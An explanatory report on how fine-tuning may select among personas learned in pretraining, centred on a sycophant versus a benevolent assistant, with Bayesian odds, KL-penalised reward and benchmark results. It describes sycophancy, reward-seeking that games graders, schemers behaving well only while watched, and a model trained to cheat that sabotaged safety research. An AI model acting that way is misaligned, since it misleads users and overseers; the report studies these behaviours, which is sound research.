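# Fine-tuning as selection among pretrained personas: the sycophant and the sincerely benevolent assistant

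## Base models, personas and the two candidate assistants

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or ratings of the behaviour they want. On one account, the network has already learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning mostly changes how likely the network is to answer as each of them. It then matters which character the training favours, but a sycophant and a sincerely benevolent assistant are hard to tell apart because they behave alike most of the time.

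Suppose a user writes that she will quit her job next month to open a candle shop. She attaches her plan and says she can't wait to hear what the assistant thinks. The plan projects $5,000 in monthly sales and $3,000 in rent, but leaves out wax and wages. A sycophant, meaning a character who says whatever wins approval, tells her that the idea is charming and the numbers look promising. A benevolent character, who wants what is good for her for its own sake and will risk displeasing her, points out the missing costs and tells her that rent alone would take 60% of her sales. It also suggests that she might try a market stall before she resigns.

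If she asks how many grams there are in 12 ounces of wax, both characters say about 340. The sycophant gives the right figure because a wrong one would annoy her, and the benevolent character gives it because she needs it. A developer who rewards that answer can't tell which character gave it, and much of what people ask an assistant is like this. Only prompts like the candle-shop plan, called distinguishing examples here, separate the characters. Even these can fail to do so, because a sycophant may try to please the grader who scores the answers rather than the user who reads them. If it knows that the grader likes candour, it will be candid about the rent.

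### What a base model learns

A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. Formally, it learns a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to what the document's author actually wrote next, whether or not it is true or kind.

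This task takes more than grammar and general knowledge. To continue an argument for an odd belief, it helps to know what else people who hold that belief tend to believe. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a small demonstration in which the writer pasted 143 words of a colleague's recent article into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The model identified the colleague, although the article was newer than the model.

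*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with a toy experiment, using an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions written by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels.

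The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article the trained network produced looked like the work of a single author: 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the other 36% only an O-type author. The network also encoded the author's type, which a simple linear classifier recovered with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This encoding affected what the network wrote, since it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time when Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles. The network learned to infer the author because the next proposition depends on who is writing, so inferring the author reduces its prediction errors. The beliefs about the toy world are the authors' rather than the network's, and the network can imitate any of those authors.

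Real models do something similar, though less cleanly. Andreas discusses tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered roughly 38% of them truthfully. With a preface attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and with a preface full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. None of the prefaces contained information about the test questions, so the difference came from whose answers the model was predicting. Still, the model got 42% wrong even with the professor preface, and Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs and goals.

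A persona here is a character that the model can imitate, with coherent traits, beliefs and aims. The model can imitate many personas because its pretraining text includes real people, fictional people and many fictional robots.

### From prediction to the Assistant

A base model makes a poor assistant. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a request for the capital of Germany, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. Understanding AI explains that the solution is to lay the text out as a dialogue, with a user label before the question and an assistant label after it, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. The character whose turns the model writes in this dialogue is the Assistant. At this stage, the layout determines very little about the character, including whether it sounds robotic, sarcastic or warm.

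Post-training, which covers all the training after the base model, fills the character in. It usually has three ingredients.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on dialogues and learns to predict the Assistant's replies, which were written in advance, often by people. The method is the same as in pretraining but uses a much narrower range of text.

In preference training, people or other models compare several replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in early 2022. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate scoring model. With either method, the training signal is someone's approval, which is what the sycophant seeks.

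In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model that predicts human ratings, as it did for InstructGPT, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers call training with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Persona directions and steering

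For each token a model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Some character traits correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more of the trait appears in the text. Anthropic calls these directions persona vectors and describes them as controlling a model's character traits. This report uses the term persona directions.

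Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a recipe for finding one in a base model. They write a prompt that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it. Since a base model has not learned to obey instructions, the prompts describe a person. Alex, say, means to cause harm, and Alex has just found his neighbour's lost wallet. The model continues both versions many times. A second model scores each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers throw out those that fail on either count. They then average the activations over the remaining text from each side and subtract:

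v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Steering uses the result in the other direction. While the model writes, the researchers add a scaled copy of v to its activations at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, μ is the typical size of activations at that layer, and c sets the steering strength. A positive c strengthens the trait, and subtracting the direction weakens it.

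Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to the published training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The traits included "evil" and "sycophantic", the latter meaning agreement with the user regardless of correctness. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from very early snapshots still steered the finished assistant, after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO weakened the steering most, so the same push along the evil or the sycophantic direction produced less of the trait afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning had weakened it only for rudeness, and reinforcement learning added little. The researchers infer that pretraining forms the personas and post-training changes how strongly they are expressed.

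The first half of that inference is well supported, at least for this model and for a second one, Apertus-8B, on which the results held up qualitatively. Steering can't establish the second half, because a researcher might be able to push a finished assistant towards flattery even if ordinary post-training moved it by a different route. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also say that nobody has defined "persona" precisely, and they treat it as a behavioural disposition. A "sycophantic" direction in this sense tracks a habit of agreeing, which is much less than a person.

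### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The question of which character training selects is older than the tools for studying it. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He gets no résumés or references, so he has to choose using a work trial or interview he designs himself. Three kinds of applicant can all pass such a test. Saints want to look after his long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever makes him happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of his instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

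The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring stands for training, which searches through possible models for one that performs well. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make money. A Sycophant may put their money into Ponzi schemes that show excellent returns on paper. Once the customers find out, the trainers can penalise the behaviour, but this might teach the model either to care about the customers or just to hide such schemes better.

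Cotra's Saint is close to the benevolent persona but stricter, because it has exactly the goals its developers want it to have. Her Schemer acts as a Saint would for as long as anyone is checking, so no reply about a candle shop will expose it, and identifying it takes different evidence. The Sycophant's replies do expose it when what wins approval differs from what is good for the user.

Cotra uses an invented category of object, the "thneeb", to illustrate why training might find one type rather than another. All the example thneebs are red and have the same shape. Shown one new object with the right shape and another with the right colour, most people pick the one with the right shape, while neural networks usually pick the one with the right colour. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so neither choice is a mistake, and the difference comes from the initial biases of people and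 networks. For assistants, optimists expect the Saint to be easy for training to find, like the colour rule, while pessimists expect the Schemer to be easy to find and the Saint unnatural. Cotra says that most people's arguments on this question rely heavily on intuitions they find hard to explain.

Her sketch of training begins with a randomly initialized network, so the leanings come from the training procedure. Work on language models in 2022 suggested a different starting point. Andreas's account of how language models represent authors was one part of this work. "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, was another, published that September, shortly before ChatGPT. Earlier theorists had sorted future AI into types such as agents, which pursue goals, and oracles, which answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that models like GPT are none of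 these. The essay distinguishes the simulator from the characters it simulates, much as the laws of physics are distinct from the people who live under them. The same simulator can run characters who want opposite things.

If that is right, training doesn't have to create a Saint or a Sycophant from scratch. Human writing is full of flatterers and honest friends, and the base model can already imitate both. Training's bias toward one or the other would then depend on how probable each character was before fine-tuning began, which researchers can try to measure.

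### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, named and set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They do not claim the view is original, and they credit Andreas and janus, among others.

On this account, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, including a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant. Training on a prompt x paired with a reply y raises the weight of hypotheses on which the Assistant would say y and lowers the weight of those on which it would say something else. The next section uses probability to describe how large these changes are. To predict how the trained model will behave, one asks what the Assistant, as the network now models it, would do.

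Training still leaves a distribution over personas, so the conversation can keep shifting it. Understanding AI describes a bad case, in which one sycophantic reply becomes part of the text the model is continuing and so makes another more likely.

Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no persona in the pretraining text knew. They also accept that the Assistant need not be one consistent character across all contexts, that the network may drop the role or play it badly, and that their account may not cover everything an assistant does. These concessions are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a reply that no plausible character would give can be explained as a new skill, a lapse from the role or a bad performance of it. The theory is most useful where someone has used it to predict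 a result in advance.

They treat the last concession, about completeness, as the large open question. At one extreme, the network has alien aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system, and every aim belongs to some character running on it. One case in between matters for sycophancy. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might maintain several personas, estimate from moment to moment whether the user is getting bored, and switch personas when she is. A search for a sycophantic character would then find none, because no individual persona wants to please her, even though the system as a whole seeks her approval.

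A small experiment in the same post counts against the purest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is about to flip a coin. The assistant will work out a probability with dice if the coin lands heads, and help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base model gave each outcome about half the time. So post-training had changed how the model writes the user's turns as well as the Assistant's. This result is consistent both with the Assistant's preferences leaking into the other voices the network writes and with the network itself having acquired preferences.

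The account may also become less accurate as post-training grows. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, points out that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that heavier post-training might make assistants less like characters. The researchers' impression is that the account predicted behaviour no worse over that year, but they offer no measurement to support this.

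### A concept or a whole character

Preference training rewards replies that raters like. A network could respond by strengthening a single concept, something like "the rater approves of this", and writing whatever scores well on it. It would then flatter the candle-shop owner without adopting a flatterer's persona. Discussions of personas tend to obscure this possibility, which is simpler than the rival view that training raises the probability of a whole character, along with all of that character's traits.

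Anthropic illustrates the second view with a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. According to its account, the model learns to write bad code but also infers what sort of person cheats, perhaps someone subversive or malicious, and then acts like that person elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment, the model sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task emergent misalignment, and a later section describes the experiments.

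The two views lead to different predictions about behaviour outside the training task. If fine-tuning a model only to praise weak business plans strengthened the approval concept, the model should also praise weak poems and agree with mistaken claims about history, since those replies please people too. It should act much as it did before when nobody's approval is at stake. For example, if it is running an overnight job and finds its own mistake in a log that no one will read, the approval concept does not affect whether it corrects the mistake.

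If training selected a character, we can reasonably look for its other traits in that log. Someone who tells a stranger to stake her savings on a bad plan is probably careless with the truth in other ways. He may cover up his errors, tell the bank one thing and the borrower another, or describe himself as a person who likes to be liked. How much of this we should expect to see depends on which traits go together in human writing, so we can't make a firm prediction from the character view until someone has guessed or measured that.

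The same reasoning applies to the benevolent persona. Suppose a model is trained only on frank replies to business plans. If this strengthens its concept of candour, it should become frank about poems too. If it takes on a benevolent character, it should also decline to help a business owner disguise her rent in a loan application, even though she would be grateful for the help.

A model trained to flatter people's plans might also flatter their poems, whether it had adopted a whole sycophantic character or only learned to seek approval, so this kind of generalization does not distinguish the two views. More informative tests look for traits that have little to do with approval but are common among people who flatter, or put the model in situations where flattering someone would make them approve of it less. The answer could also lie in between. A network may store "seeks approval" as one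 concept, with strong links to "hides mistakes" and weak links to "wishes people harm". Training on flattery would then bring in only part of a character.

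## How training evidence would shift the odds between two characters

In the persona selection model, each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have written it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, so a developer can work out when the base model's leanings determine the outcome and when the feedback does.

### The mixture and the odds rule

Suppose a model answers a prompt as if it first picked a persona at random and then wrote what that persona would write. For a prompt x and a reply y, the probability of the reply is

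p(y | x) = w₁ · p₁(y | x) + w₂ · p₂(y | x) + …

Here p₁(y | x) is the probability that the first persona gives reply y to prompt x, and w₁ is its weight, the probability that the model writes as that persona. The weights add up to 1. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to play assigned personas, uses a continuous version of this formula in which the weights also depend on the prompt. The formula describes only the model's behaviour, so the network need not contain one part that selects a persona and another that generates its replies.

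Now suppose a developer trains the model on reply y₁ to prompt x₁. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies each persona's weight by the probability that persona gave to the reply, then divides by the total:

new w₁ = w₁ · p₁(y₁ | x₁) / p(y₁ | x₁)

The denominator is the same for every persona, so it cancels when we divide the sycophant's new weight (S) by the benevolent persona's (B):

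new w_S / new w_B = (w_S / w_B) × p_S(y₁ | x₁) / p_B(y₁ | x₁)

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the example is under one persona than under the other. Each further example multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so after n examples

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

This holds however many other personas the model can play, because their weights appear only in the denominator.

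### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the base model's odds are 4 to 1 for the sycophant, or 80% to 20% if these are the only two characters. The developer first trains on a thousand examples like the question about ounces of wax, where both characters are equally likely to give the reply in the example. Each example has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

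The developer then adds ten distinguishing examples like the candle-shop plan. Each training reply is frank, and the benevolent persona has a 75% chance of giving it, three times the sycophant's 25%. Together the ten examples shift the odds by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, so the odds of the sycophant become 4 to 59,049, or about 1 to 14,800. Two such examples would have been enough to put the benevolent persona ahead, and 13 would have been enough even if the prior odds had favored the sycophant by a million to one.

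The result is very different if the graders are less consistent. Suppose they reward the flattering reply on six of the ten prompts and the frank one on four. The six multiply the sycophant's odds by 729 and the four divide them by 81, so the odds rise ninefold, from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1. An even split would have left them at 4 to 1. The prior therefore decides the outcome when distinguishing examples are few or evenly balanced, but a long run of feedback that leans one way will outweigh almost any prior. Real approval ratings can lean towards flattery, as a later section on an April 2025 ChatGPT update describes.

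The thousand neutral examples may also be less neutral than they look. Two replies can both give 12 ounces as 340 grams, but only one may open with praise for the question. If the raters slightly prefer the praise, and the sycophant is just 1% more likely to write the preferred wording, the ratios multiply to about 21,000 in the sycophant's favor over a thousand examples. That almost cancels the evidence from the ten frank replies and leaves the odds at 1.4 to 1 for the sycophant. A developer who checks only prompts where the characters would disagree on substance could miss most of the evidence.

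### Rewards in place of examples

The odds rule suits supervised fine-tuning, where the model has a reply to copy. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that a common form of reinforcement learning has a structure similar to the odds rule.

Developers who train on human preferences usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Training then tries to maximise

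average reward − β · KL(new model, starting model)

where β sets how costly it is to leave the starting model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text and never writes anything else. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point to lost fluency and variety in tasks from translation to dialogue. With the penalty, the best policy is

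π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting distribution, r(y) is the reward for text y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A small β makes each point of reward count as strong evidence.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

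Korbak and colleagues do not discuss personas, but their result yields persona weights if the starting distribution is a mixture. Take a single prompt, and let A_S be the average of exp(r/β) over the replies the sycophant would give to it. Let A_B be the same average for the benevolent persona. Putting the mixture in place of π₀ gives a new mixture, in which

new w_S / new w_B = (w_S / w_B) × (A_S / A_B)

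Training also changes each persona's replies. In the sycophant's part of the mixture, it multiplies the probability of reply y by exp(r(y)/β) / A_S, so high-scoring replies become more common. The same happens in the benevolent persona's part.

In a numerical example, the prior odds stay at 4 to 1 and the candle-shop plan can get one of two replies, one flattering and one frank. The sycophant flatters 75% of the time and the benevolent persona 25%. Graders give the flattering reply a reward of 1 and the frank reply 0, and β is 0.5, so exp(r/β) is 7.39 for flattery and 1 for frankness. Then A_S = 0.75 × 7.39 + 0.25 = 5.79 and A_B = 0.25 × 7.39 + 0.75 = 2.60, which gives a ratio A_S/A_B of 2.23.

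| On the candle-shop prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odds, sycophant to benevolent persona | 4 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |
| Sycophant flatters | 75% | 96% |
| Benevolent persona flatters | 25% | 71% |
| Model as a whole flatters | 65% | 93% |

If only the weights on the two characters had changed, the model would flatter 70% of the time. Most of the rise from 65% to 93% therefore comes from changes within the characters. The "benevolent" persona flatters 71% of the time on this prompt, so it is no longer benevolent, at least on this prompt. This is awkward for the selection account, because the penalised objective does not favour choosing a different character over altering the existing ones.

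The result also applies to each prompt separately, so the change on the candle-shop prompt depends only on the scores of replies to that prompt. A prompt that never comes up in training has no scores, so the best policy keeps the starting distribution for it. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a model rewarded for flattery about business plans will respond to poems exactly as it did before.

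Real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can alter the replies to another. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters, in which case training finds an approximation. If the easiest way to get more flattery about candle shops is to raise the sycophant's weight everywhere, the shift will carry over to poems. That this is the easiest way is a further assumption about how networks learn, and only experiments can support it. The odds rule implicitly makes the same assumption by giving each persona one weight for all prompts.

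Actual training departs from the theorem in other ways. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view does not explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Doubts about the prior and the updating

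The odds rule multiplies, so a persona that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. The benevolent persona may not be in the prior at all. Human writing contains plenty of candid doctors, editors and friends, but its best-known artificial characters include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues add that fiction rarely shows some traits they want in an assistant, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory.

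The usual reply is that the Assistant can borrow its character from people, and that developers can write the missing examples themselves. This is convincing for the candle shop, since people ordinarily tell a friend when her plan omits wages. It is less convincing for situations no person has faced, such as advising millions of people at once. The benevolent persona probably starts with some weight, but the danger is that it starts with so little that another character fits the feedback first.

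A second doubt is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score on the training examples, does not calculate Bayes' rule. It can make a frank reply more probable by raising the weight of a frank character or by making an existing character franker. Also, if the developer runs through the same ten examples three times, the network learns from them three times, whereas Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once.

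Some evidence suggests that the approximation is reasonable in simple cases. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial documents, each written by one of five random processes, which play the role of personas in human text. They then fine-tuned each network on documents from only one process. To measure the change, they gave the network longer and longer runs of examples from each process and recorded how well it predicted the next one. They fitted these curves with a formula that has separate terms for the prior probability of each process and for how well the network models it.

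Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the network's knowledge of each process largely intact, as expected under the selection account. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed. DPO did more damage, lowering the probability of correct continuations even for the process it was meant to favour. This is a reason for caution here, because approval enters most directly through preference training.

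Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the curves about as well. But when the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve from the networks before fine-tuning, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best. The Bayesian formula is therefore a useful approximation for toy networks after light supervised training, and a less certain one for a large assistant after months of reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict claim that fine-tuning is the same as conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

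The odds rule also treats every example as independent evidence. Ten business-plan prompts written by one contractor under one set of guidelines may carry little more information than two or three. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a way to discount them. It models how a language model shifts between two concepts, including personas, as examples accumulate in its prompt:

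log posterior odds = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, and m is the strength of any steering that researchers apply to the model's activations. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the data. When α is above zero, each new example adds less than the one before.

Discounting can greatly change the result in the invented example. If α were 0.5 and the first example still had a ratio of 3, ten frank replies would multiply the benevolent persona's odds by about 32 instead of 59,049, putting it ahead by 8 to 1. The prior would matter much more, and a developer would need many more examples to overcome an unfavorable prior. However, the equation describes examples in a prompt, and the discount for training examples could be larger or smaller.

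### Characters in between

Most people fall somewhere between the pure flatterer and the fearless truth-teller. A kind but conflict-averse friend, for example, might want the candle-shop owner to succeed and still shrink from telling her about the missing wages. If the model can also play this friend, the odds between the sycophant and the benevolent persona stay correct, but the friend may be more probable than either.

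Suppose the friend is frank half the time. The mixed feedback in the invented example rewarded six flattering replies and four frank ones. He fits that evidence 1.4 times as well as the sycophant and nearly 13 times as well as the benevolent persona. If he begins with the same weight as the sycophant, he ends with 58% of the total, the sycophant with 41%, and the benevolent persona with about 1%. The odds between the sycophant and the benevolent persona are still 36 to 1, but users will now mostly meet the friend.

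Mixed characters matter less when the feedback is consistent. Ten frank replies out of ten favour the benevolent persona over the conflict-averse friend by about 58 to 1. But graders may be inconsistent in a systematic way. If they reward frankness about spreadsheets and flattery about poems, a character who is frank about spreadsheets and flattering about poems fits the feedback well. A character who works out what each grader wants would fit even better, and training may produce this reward-seeker instead of the sycophant or the benevolent persona.

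### From masked shoggoth to operating system

Even if training selects the benevolent persona with near certainty, that persona might not control everything the system does. Marks and colleagues leave this question of completeness open.

On the "masked shoggoth" view, the Assistant is only a mask for the network's own goals. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction and a popular internet drawing of one in a friendly mask. If this view is right, the network could stop acting as the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. Odds of 14,800 to 1 for the benevolent persona would then apply only to the mask, and the developer would still know little about the network's own goals.

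The strictest version of the opposite, operating-system view treats the finished assistant as a pure predictor of text. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they have no aims of their own.

A network that switches between personas, as in the earlier example of keeping users engaged, falls between these views. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. The developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. The user is misled either way, but in the second case no character is dishonest. Flattery could work the same way if the network switched to a naive enthusiast whenever a user shared a business plan, and that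 character sincerely thought the candle shop would thrive.

Human-like aims could also lie outside the Assistant, in two ways. Another persona might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and might change the role to serve its own aims. Or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, although the Assistant has no such plan.

The evidence fits several of these views, and Marks and colleagues do not think it settles much. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue layout, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. This counts against a network that pursues its own goals in every setting. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a plain document on making anthrax, it changed the subject every time, which a pure predictor would not do.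 Researchers comparing models before and after post-training have also found a few internal features that exist only afterwards, under 1% of the total in one study.

One reason to expect the persona to explain most of an assistant's behaviour is that post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence for this is mixed. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but small models seem to have learned hard chess puzzles from scratch. A second reason is that a pretrained network already has the machinery for playing characters with goals, and reusing it is probably easier than building something new. Reinforcement learning can still build something new, since networks that began with random parameters, saw no human games and had no characters to draw on have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

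Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, because longer training gives the network more chance to develop goals that belong to no persona. They are less sure that the second will weaken. Reusing personas might stop being the easy option if developers trained models on work with no human counterpart, such as reading industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But text about today's assistants ends up in later models' pretraining data, which gives those models a fuller AI character to reuse.

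The second reason looks strongest for conversation. The pretraining text contains many examples of people flattering and advising one another, so a network that has to discuss a candle shop is likely to use what it learned from them. The reason looks weaker for long technical tasks scored by automatic checks, where knowledge of human characters is less useful for getting a high score.

### Separating the prior from the feedback

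We can't infer the prior odds from the fact that a finished assistant flatters its users. In the invented example, three different histories lead to the same result.

| Prior odds | Flattering replies rewarded, out of ten | Posterior odds for the sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 36 to 1 for the sycophant | 5 | 36 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 for the sycophant | 6 | 36 to 1 |
| 9 to 4 for the benevolent persona | 7 | 36 to 1 |

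The most direct way to estimate the prior is to test the base model before any fine-tuning. Researchers can format prompts as dialogues, choosing ones the two characters would answer differently, then sample many replies and count the flattering ones. Converting that count into a prior requires knowing how often each character flatters. A flattery rate of 65% implies a weight of 80% for the sycophant if the sycophant flatters 75% of the time and the benevolent assistant 25%, but a single character who flatters 65% of the time would produce the same rate.

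Putting two distinguishing prompts in one dialogue helps tell these cases apart. With the two characters, the second reply would be flattering 71% of the time after a flattering first reply, but 54% of the time after a frank one. With the single character, it would be flattering 65% of the time after either. A gap would suggest that the model is inferring which character is speaking, though it could also be copying the tone of the first reply.

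Another method is to count how many frank examples the prompt must contain before the base model mostly answers frankly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* estimates prior odds from this kind of count. If each example had a likelihood ratio of 3 and counted in full, a model that needed two examples would have a much weaker prior against frankness than one that needed 13.

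Fine-tuning experiments can separate the effects of pretraining and feedback more cleanly. Researchers could take two base models pretrained on different text, train both on feedback that favors one character, then repeat the training from the same base models with feedback that favors the other. Differences between the two models after the same feedback would reflect their priors, along with any difference in how readily they learn. Differences between the two trained versions of one base model would reflect the feedback. Comparing ChatGPT with Claude can't separate these effects, because the two differ in both pretraining and feedback.

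## Sycophancy measured in models before fine-tuning

Several teams have tested base models for sycophancy since 2022, and their results are the closest thing available to a direct measurement of the prior odds. The results range from almost no sycophancy to a great deal. Much of the variation comes from the different kinds of pressure the teams applied, and some from differences between the base models.

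### An early disagreement

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write short introductions by imaginary users. In one, Mark says he researches natural language processing and rejects the claim that most work on interpreting models is misguided. He then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. A score of 50% on such questions is neutral, meaning the assistant sides with users as often as against them.

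Perez and colleagues found that large models had a strong tendency to give the user's answer, and that this tendency grew with model size. It appeared even without training on human feedback, and the amount of such training made little difference. This suggested that the agreeable character was already the more likely one before any rater had rewarded it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Wei and colleagues, who found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more.

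The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found the Anthropic result startling, because a base model has no information about this particular assistant that would justify such a confident prediction that it agrees with Mark. In 2023 nostalgebraist ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user about 54% of the time, and larger base models agreed no more often than smaller ones. Only some of the later, tuned models agreed clearly more often. An OpenAI employee then tried the base version of GPT-4 and got 57%.

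Readers suggested several differences in method that might explain the gap. Perez, whose team had counted how often the agreeable answer was more probable, asked whether nostalgebraist had instead averaged its probability. Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with the opening words of an answer. Nostalgebraist tried both changes, and neither affected the results much.

A third suggestion was that "zero steps" did not mean a pure base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started its human-feedback training from a model already tuned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. That tuning would plausibly make agreeable replies more likely. But when nostalgebraist raised this possibility, Perez answered that the paper had used no such step before the human-feedback training. If he is right, the explanation must lie elsewhere,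 perhaps in the two companies' pretraining text.

Perez and colleagues attributed agreement in base models to pretraining text, which includes many conversations, on sites such as Reddit, between people with similar views. A model trained on these may continue Mark's introduction with a reply from someone who shares his opinion. That person says what he believes, so he isn't a sycophant, but his reply would score the same on the test as a sycophant's.

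### Three benchmarks at every stage

Outsiders can now repeat this work on models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on each copy of three such models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model.

The opinion benchmark uses Perez and colleagues' introductions on NLP, philosophy and politics. Each model answered every question three times, and a second model judged whether each reply sided with the user. Yang and colleagues discarded replies that took no clear side.

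SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. It uses 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions. For each correct answer, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer and rebuttals of increasing strength that argue for it. The weakest only asserts the wrong answer, a stronger one adds that the user is an expert, and the strongest cites a journal article that doesn't exist. Each rebuttal appeared both after the tested model's answer and, in a fresh prompt, before the question. The score is the share of these trials in which a correct answer became a wrong one.

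ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, which means protecting the image users want to have of themselves. Its prompts include requests for advice, loaded statements, and posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Yang and colleagues averaged four measures: how often the model emotionally validates people seeking advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, validates the blameworthy Reddit posters, and accepts the premise of a loaded statement.

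The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and in the finished assistant.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion agreement | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |
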